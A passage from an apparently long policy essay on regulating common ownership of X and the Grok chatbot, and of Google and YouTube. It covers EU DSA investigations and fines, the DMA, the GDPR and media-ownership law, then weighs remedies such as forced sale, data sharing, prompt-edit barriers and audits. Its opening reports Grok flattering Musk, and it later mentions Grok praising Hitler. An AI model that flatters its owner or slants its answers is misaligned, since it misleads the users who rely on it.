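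Grok has also erred in Musk's favor. In November 2025, its answers to users included claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and had one of the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed adversarial prompting for the praise, and Grok's account deleted many of the replies.

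## Laws that apply to joint ownership, and proposed remedies

No general law in the EU, the UK or the United States forbids a company from owning both a social network and a chatbot. Regulators have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as making platforms safer, keeping markets open and protecting personal data. Nearly all of these laws apply to Google, but several do not apply to SpaceX, even though Grok and X are more closely connected than any other model and platform.

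### Risk duties under the DSA

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, YouTube and Facebook. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, these platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, public debate, fundamental rights, health and children. The law lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

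The duty covers a platform's service and its "related systems", but whether that includes Grok is disputed. None of the three annual risk reports X has filed assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Based on the legal and technical ties between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If X can leave Grok out, the duty does not cover the connection between platform and model at all.

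On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. The immediate cause was a large number of sexualised images that users had made with Grok, some of them of children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X may also have been required to submit a special risk report before launching Grok's features. Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reported that the Commission could impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes.

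The same day, the Commission widened the investigation of X's recommender system that it had opened in December 2023 to cover the switch to a Grok-based one. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists the articles that X may have broken, all of which concern assessing and reducing risk. The Commission could therefore win on the recommender by showing that X never properly checked for bias, without proving that the feed favours Musk. For example, it could show that X didn't test whether Grok labels left-wing and right-wing posts by the same standard.

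That makes the case easier to bring, but winning it might not change much. A slanted feed is usually lawful, unlike sexualised images of children, which are illegal everywhere in the EU. X could respond with a thorough report that rates the political risk as low, and the Commission would then have to argue about how much slant is too much.

Two other cases suggest that the Commission will challenge weak assessments. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. On December 3 it made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, partly because Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how serious the scams were. Vergnolle treated the Grok inquiry as still undecided that day, more than ten months after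 it began.

### The €120 million fine

The Commission has already fined X once under the DSA, in December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark misled users, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern Grok or the politics of the feed.

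*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's reviewers spent 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a checkmark, that X's ad archive contained only 58 percent of a sample of ads French users had seen, and that X had rejected 95.8 percent of researchers' applications for data as of May 2024. The last breach is the most relevant to joint ownership, because researchers need this access to measure what X's feed and Grok do.

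The decision touched on ranking only where it discussed the extra visibility X gives subscribers' replies, which is greatest for the more expensive subscriptions. The Commission treated this as part of the deception about checkmarks and didn't rule on whether X may sell visibility. Geese (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament, objected in *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal* that the "central lever of manipulation remains untouched" until the Commission rules on the algorithms.

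In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access. X must give eligible researchers public data for free and stop forbidding them by contract from scraping it, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to do so, and then an outside auditor will check. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

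### Whether the AI parent answers for the platform

The European Commission's (2026) decision lists X's Irish subsidiary, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk as the parties that must pay. This list may be the decision's most important part for joint ownership. X.AI Holdings had been the parent of both X and the company that develops Grok since March 2025.

The DSA puts its duties on the "provider" of a service but never defines the word. The Commission reasoned that a provider is an economic unit, which can include several companies and the person who controls them. X.AI Holdings indirectly owned all of X's Irish subsidiary, and EU competition law presumes that a parent with 100 percent of the shares has decisive influence over the subsidiary. The Commission cited Musk's announcements about checkmarks and ending free data access as evidence of his control. X had replied that its Irish company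 would make all decisions about the service in the EU. The Commission answered that a subsidiary can't guarantee compliance if its parent makes the strategic decisions.

X.AI Holdings sued in February 2026 to annul the decision (Case T-120/26). EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight arguments. The central one is that "provider" doesn't cover everyone linked to a service by shareholdings, and that the Commission took the idea of an economic unit from competition law without legislators' permission. X.AI Holdings also objects that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. The court could reduce or cancel its fine on that ground without deciding who counts as a provider.

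X's companies and Musk have brought separate cases, and in September the US government applied to support them. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission ignored the legal separation between a company and its shareholders and drew in American businesses with no connection to X. The second complaint fits the early investigation better than the final decision. In 2024 the Commission had treated SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company as part of the provider, but the decision names none of them. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the Commission was still preparing to defend the fine in court in late September.

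Whether SpaceX counts as part of the provider affects the size of future fines, which can reach 6 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission had not based X's first fine, of €120 million, on Musk's wider businesses. But SpaceX has since bought X's parent, and its 2025 revenue was about $18.5 billion. If SpaceX is part of the provider, the maximum fine based on that revenue is about $1.1 billion, nearly eight times the first fine.

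Even if the Commission won completely, X.AI Holdings would be held responsible for X's failures because it owns X, but the court would not have decided that Grok is one of X's related systems. The decision also doesn't name the company that writes Grok's prompt, which was a sister company of X. The Commission must also establish that Grok is a related system before it can use the DSA against what Grok tells people on X.

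### Competition law and Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large firms that the European Commission designates. It bars them from combining personal data from different services without users' consent and from ranking their own services above rivals' similar ones. Google and Meta are gatekeepers. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X, finding that X wasn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Unless the Commission revisits that decision, SpaceX can combine X and Grok data without breaking the DMA, though it still has to follow data protection law.

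On July 23, 2026, the European Commission decided that Google Search had broken the rule against self-preferencing. *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) lists Google's services for comparing prices and for finding flights, trains and hotels among those that Search favoured. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at €460 million, or 0.13 percent of turnover; the legal maximum is 10 percent. *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (Euronews, 2026) reports that this fine was part of a €890 million total, which the Commission imposed despite the threat of new US tariffs.

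The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to AI answers that cite YouTube too often, but it would need better evidence than citation counts. YouTube's share of citations in AI Overviews is only slightly higher than in Perplexity's answers, and the older Google Shopping dispute depended on evidence about how the ranking software worked.

In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. The Commission will also examine whether Google gives itself privileged access to this content and so puts rival developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission was asking publishers whether they would use Google's new AI opt-out,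 according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) reports that a press association in France has asked the competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews.

Resolving one of the two complaints about YouTube could worsen the other. The Commission could end Google's privilege by letting rivals train on the same videos, but that would spread creators' work further without their agreement. It could instead let creators refuse Google, as they can already refuse others. That would also put Google and its rivals on an equal footing, but everyone would have less data.

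On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals search data and to open Android to competing AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that AI chatbots qualify for the search data as well as search engines. Both get daily records for up to five years at prices based on cost.

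In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors, after ruling that it had illegally kept a monopoly in search. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and both sides appealed in early 2026. In October 2025 the UK's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving search, and to rank results fairly, including in its AI answers. The status covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, so a fair-ranking rule would not apply to every Google product that cites YouTube.

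Ordinary competition law is harder to apply to X. To force a firm to share something under EU law, a regulator usually has to show that the firm dominates a market and that rivals can't compete without what it withholds. The second point is hard to show for X, because Anthropic and OpenAI have built better models than Grok with hardly any access to the platform. A regulator could try defining a narrower market, such as AI answers about breaking news, where X's posts matter much more.

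### Data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm needs a legal ground to train on personal data. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires the firm to have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X because X's European base is in Dublin. The commission went to court in August 2024 over Grok's training, and X agreed not to use EU users' posts from that May to the start of August. In April 2025 the commission opened a broader inquiry into whether X may lawfully train Grok on Europeans' public posts. If it finds against X, it could fine the company up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover and order it to change how it handles the data.

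In the best-known ruling so far, the higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object. It also found no breach of the DMA's rule on combining data, because putting posts from two services into one training set doesn't link the records of a particular person. The ruling was provisional, and the EU's highest court could disagree. If other courts follow it, the rule on combining data will restrict personalised chatbots more than it restricts training.

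Consent rules do not address slant, since a company can have every user's consent and still teach its model the owner's opinions. Opt-outs can even create a slant if one political side opts out more often than the other. Suppose 1,000 users on each side post equally often, and 30 percent of the left and 10 percent of the right opt out. The right then makes up 900 of the 1,600 remaining users and supplies about 56 percent of the posts.

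The GDPR may be more useful against individual falsehoods. It gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, so a European politician could demand that SpaceX fix a false claim in a Grokipedia biography. National exemptions for journalism might limit this right, and it doesn't cover a biography that is accurate but one-sided.

### Media ownership law

Ownership limits for the press and broadcasting use measures that don't apply to X or Grok. Musk's share is zero under both the US limit on television reach and the German threshold for viewing share. In 2004 the US Congress barred any company from owning television stations that reach more than 39 percent of households. Germany presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over opinion if its channels attract 30 percent of viewing.

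A German case shows how hard it is to combine the influence of different media into one measure. In 2006 the country's media concentration commission blocked the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The commission had converted the influence of Springer's papers into an equivalent television audience and calculated a combined share of about 42 percent. Eight years later, Germany's highest administrative court ruled the decision unlawful because the broadcaster's actual audience was below the level at which the commission could count other media. Prat's attention share avoids the conversion by starting from the sources each person uses, but legislators would have to write it into law and pay for regular surveys.

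The European Media Freedom Act, in force across the EU since August 2025, comes closer. It requires every member state to assess mergers that could seriously affect media pluralism, including those involving online platforms that give access to media content. If a chatbot developer bought a large social network from an unrelated owner, regulators would have to consider the effect on public opinion as well as on prices.

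The merger test would probably not have covered the deals that joined X and Grok. The first came before the Act applied. The second, SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, came after, but Musk already controlled both companies, and EU merger law generally requires a change of control. A merger test also doesn't apply when a company builds its own model, as Google did with Gemini.

The Act's other protections cover media services, which have editorial responsibility for programmes or press publications. Owners of news outlets must disclose who they are, and outlets must take steps to protect editorial decisions from interference. Very large platforms must usually warn a recognised media outlet before they restrict its content. Outlets that publish AI-written material without human review or editorial control don't qualify for this warning, so Grokipedia probably wouldn't. The duty to protect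 editors from owners also doesn't clearly apply to Grok, since nobody at SpaceX edits its answers before they appear.

### Free-speech limits

ADF International (2026), a legal group that supports X's court challenge, calls the DSA a censorship law and argues that the Commission denied X due process. Censorship is a poor description of the first fine, which concerned a misleading badge and missing data and didn't require X to remove any opinions. The censorship objection will be stronger if the Commission rules that X's feed harms public debate, because officials would then be judging which mix of political posts is healthy.

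The US Constitution limits how governments can regulate platforms. The Supreme Court indicated in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards, and that a state can't interfere merely to improve the balance of views. The Court left open whether this covers a feed whose software responds only to what users do.

X's feed depends partly on software that predicts users' reactions and partly on X's own choices, since X sets the weight given to each reaction and the labelling policies. Stronger evidence that X deliberately promotes its owner's politics would also strengthen its claim that doing so is protected speech. American courts have not settled how far that protection covers a chatbot's answers. Remedies that govern access, ownership or disclosure are therefore legally safer than any rule requiring a balanced feed.

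### Separate ownership

A forced sale of X or Grok to an independent buyer would stop one person from setting both the ranking weights for X's feed and Grok's prompt. Moving them into separate companies wouldn't be enough, since Musk controlled both before xAI bought X.

If X were separated from SpaceX, SpaceX would lose its exclusive data and its main way of putting Grok in front of people. Users might also lose some convenience, but X could still hire an AI developer to answer questions under posts, and that developer could negotiate for access to the stream of posts.

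The strongest objection to a sale is that it might not reduce the bias. xAI shifted Grok's politics by editing its prompts, without using X's feed, and X's lean to the right appeared before Grok was involved in ranking. The new owners might also have strong opinions, or sign an exclusive contract that recreates the old connection. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, joint ownership makes a search firm less biased in some conditions, which is another reason for caution.

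Courts seldom order companies to sell parts of their business. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, and in November 2025 another US judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. The Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or close it, but it did so because China's government might get Americans' data. That reasoning doesn't apply to an American owner with political views.

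### Equal data access for rivals

X could be required to offer other developers the same posts that Grok gets, with the same delay and at a fair price. This would improve rivals' answers about breaking news. Auditors could also learn something about favouritism by comparing how often Grok and an outside model cite X, which they cannot do while access is unequal.

The Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers own jointly, once let its members keep local competitors out. In 1945 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this practice and that freedom of the press gave no right to shut others out. But this precedent concerned members who had combined against their competitors, and a single company has more freedom to choose its customers.

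The main drawback is the loss of privacy. People who post on X may not expect ten AI firms to keep copies, and when someone deletes a post, every firm has to delete its copy too. If each firm carries out 98 percent of deletions and their failures are independent, the chance that a deleted post disappears from all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent. Private messages and records of what each person scrolled past would be far more sensitive, so a sensible rule would cover only public posts.

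Protecting privacy in search records can make them less useful. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users without their names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A common safeguard is to remove queries that few people typed. But small search engines most need help with rare queries, and Rijo reports that Google's proposed filter would have removed more than 90 percent of unique queries. The Commission rejected the filter. Its order still includes each searcher's location at the level of a small region, so strict controls on the recipients are important.

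The best argument against equal access is that it could extend the owner's influence. If X favours certain accounts and five more companies' chatbots start searching X, those accounts' claims could appear in all six companies' answers and seem independently confirmed. Access to unranked posts would reduce this danger, but it couldn't undo the feed's effect on what people chose to post.

### A barrier between the owner and the model's instructions

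Under this remedy, Musk could set Grok's budget and general purpose but could not tell staff how Grok should answer a political question. A named editor would approve every change to the prompt, a second person would check the change, and the company would publish the text with a date. This rule would have addressed the unreviewed prompt edits of February and May 2025.

This remedy would cost little money but would slow decisions somewhat. xAI needed to act within hours when Grok began praising Hitler, so the editor would need emergency powers and would have to report any use of them afterwards.

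Newspapers have tried similar barriers with mixed results. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times in 1981, he gave the British government guarantees of editorial independence, and independent directors had to approve the hiring and firing of editors. The editor, Harold Evans, resigned about a year later and accused Murdoch of breaking the guarantees. An owner who picks the staff and controls the budget may be able to influence coverage without giving orders.

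An owner can also get around the barrier by changing the feed. In the earlier worked example, where Grok's long-run lean was b + 1.25c, equal pushes of 1 on the model (b) and the feed (c) give a lean of 2.25. A perfect barrier removes b and leaves 1.25, more than half the lean. To prevent this, the barrier would also have to cover the ranking weights and the choice of training data, which would take away much of the owner's control over the company. Courts in the United States would probably strike down a law requiring this as interference with the owner's speech, though a company could adopt such a barrier voluntarily.

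### Published source shares

Every three months, developers could publish the percentage of their model's citations that go to the owner's platform, to the owner's accounts and to text the model wrote. They could break the figures down by subject, since a small average can hide heavy reliance on X for politics. They already have the logs, and totals reveal nothing about individual users.

Outsiders could check the figures with little effort by sampling citations. If the true share is 12.7 percent, the share in a random sample of 1,000 citations will usually be within about 2 percentage points of that. A real check would need a larger sample, because citations from the same answer tend to resemble one another, and it would have to use questions like those users ask.

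Posts can influence an answer without being cited, so a firm could lower its published share of citations to its own platform by having the model read posts without linking to them. This would leave users worse informed than before. Developers should therefore count everything the search returned to the model, including sources the answer leaves out.

A disclosure rule may also face a court challenge in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to speak on controversial matters. A count of links is closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow, especially if it doesn't label any source as reliable or biased.

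### Outside audits

Auditors with access to X's systems could run the tests of ranking and labelling that outsiders can't. If Grok marked 4 percent of one side's harmless posts as spam and 2 percent of the other's, a random sample of about 1,100 harmless posts from each side would give an auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Giving auditors access is the main difficulty, because the prompts, parameters and stored labels they need contain trade secrets and personal data. Auditors also have to confirm that the system they test is the one X runs. Secure rooms on the company's premises would limit leaks but would slow the work and reduce the number of auditors.

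X left Grok out of its reports to the Commission. The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the platforms.

A government that chooses the auditor could use that choice to put pressure on a platform it dislikes. This would be harder if several approved teams ran the same tests and published their methods. The EU Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access to platform data could support such a system, if X stops rejecting nearly everyone who applies.

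### User choice of feed or model

The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Fabbri describes a Dutch case, brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, that led Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram interfaces in the Netherlands so that people could choose such a feed. Of the proposed remedies, offering this choice intrudes least on the owner's speech, because the owner can still rank the default feed as it likes. It also costs little to provide, though the platform may lose advertising revenue if people spend less time in the other feed.

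Most people keep the default feed even when they can choose one without profiling, and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that leaving X's ranked feed doesn't undo its earlier effects. A feed without profiling can also favour the owner, since X could show everyone the same posts and put Musk's at the top.

X could also let people choose which company's model answers under a post. Perplexity's bot has been available there, but users have to know about it and tag it. People may also choose a model that agrees with them. X could partly avoid this by showing two companies' verdicts together whenever someone asks for a fact-check. Readers would then see where the bots disagree without changing a setting. But X would have to display a competitor's product next to its own, which it could refuse to do in the United States on free-speech grounds.
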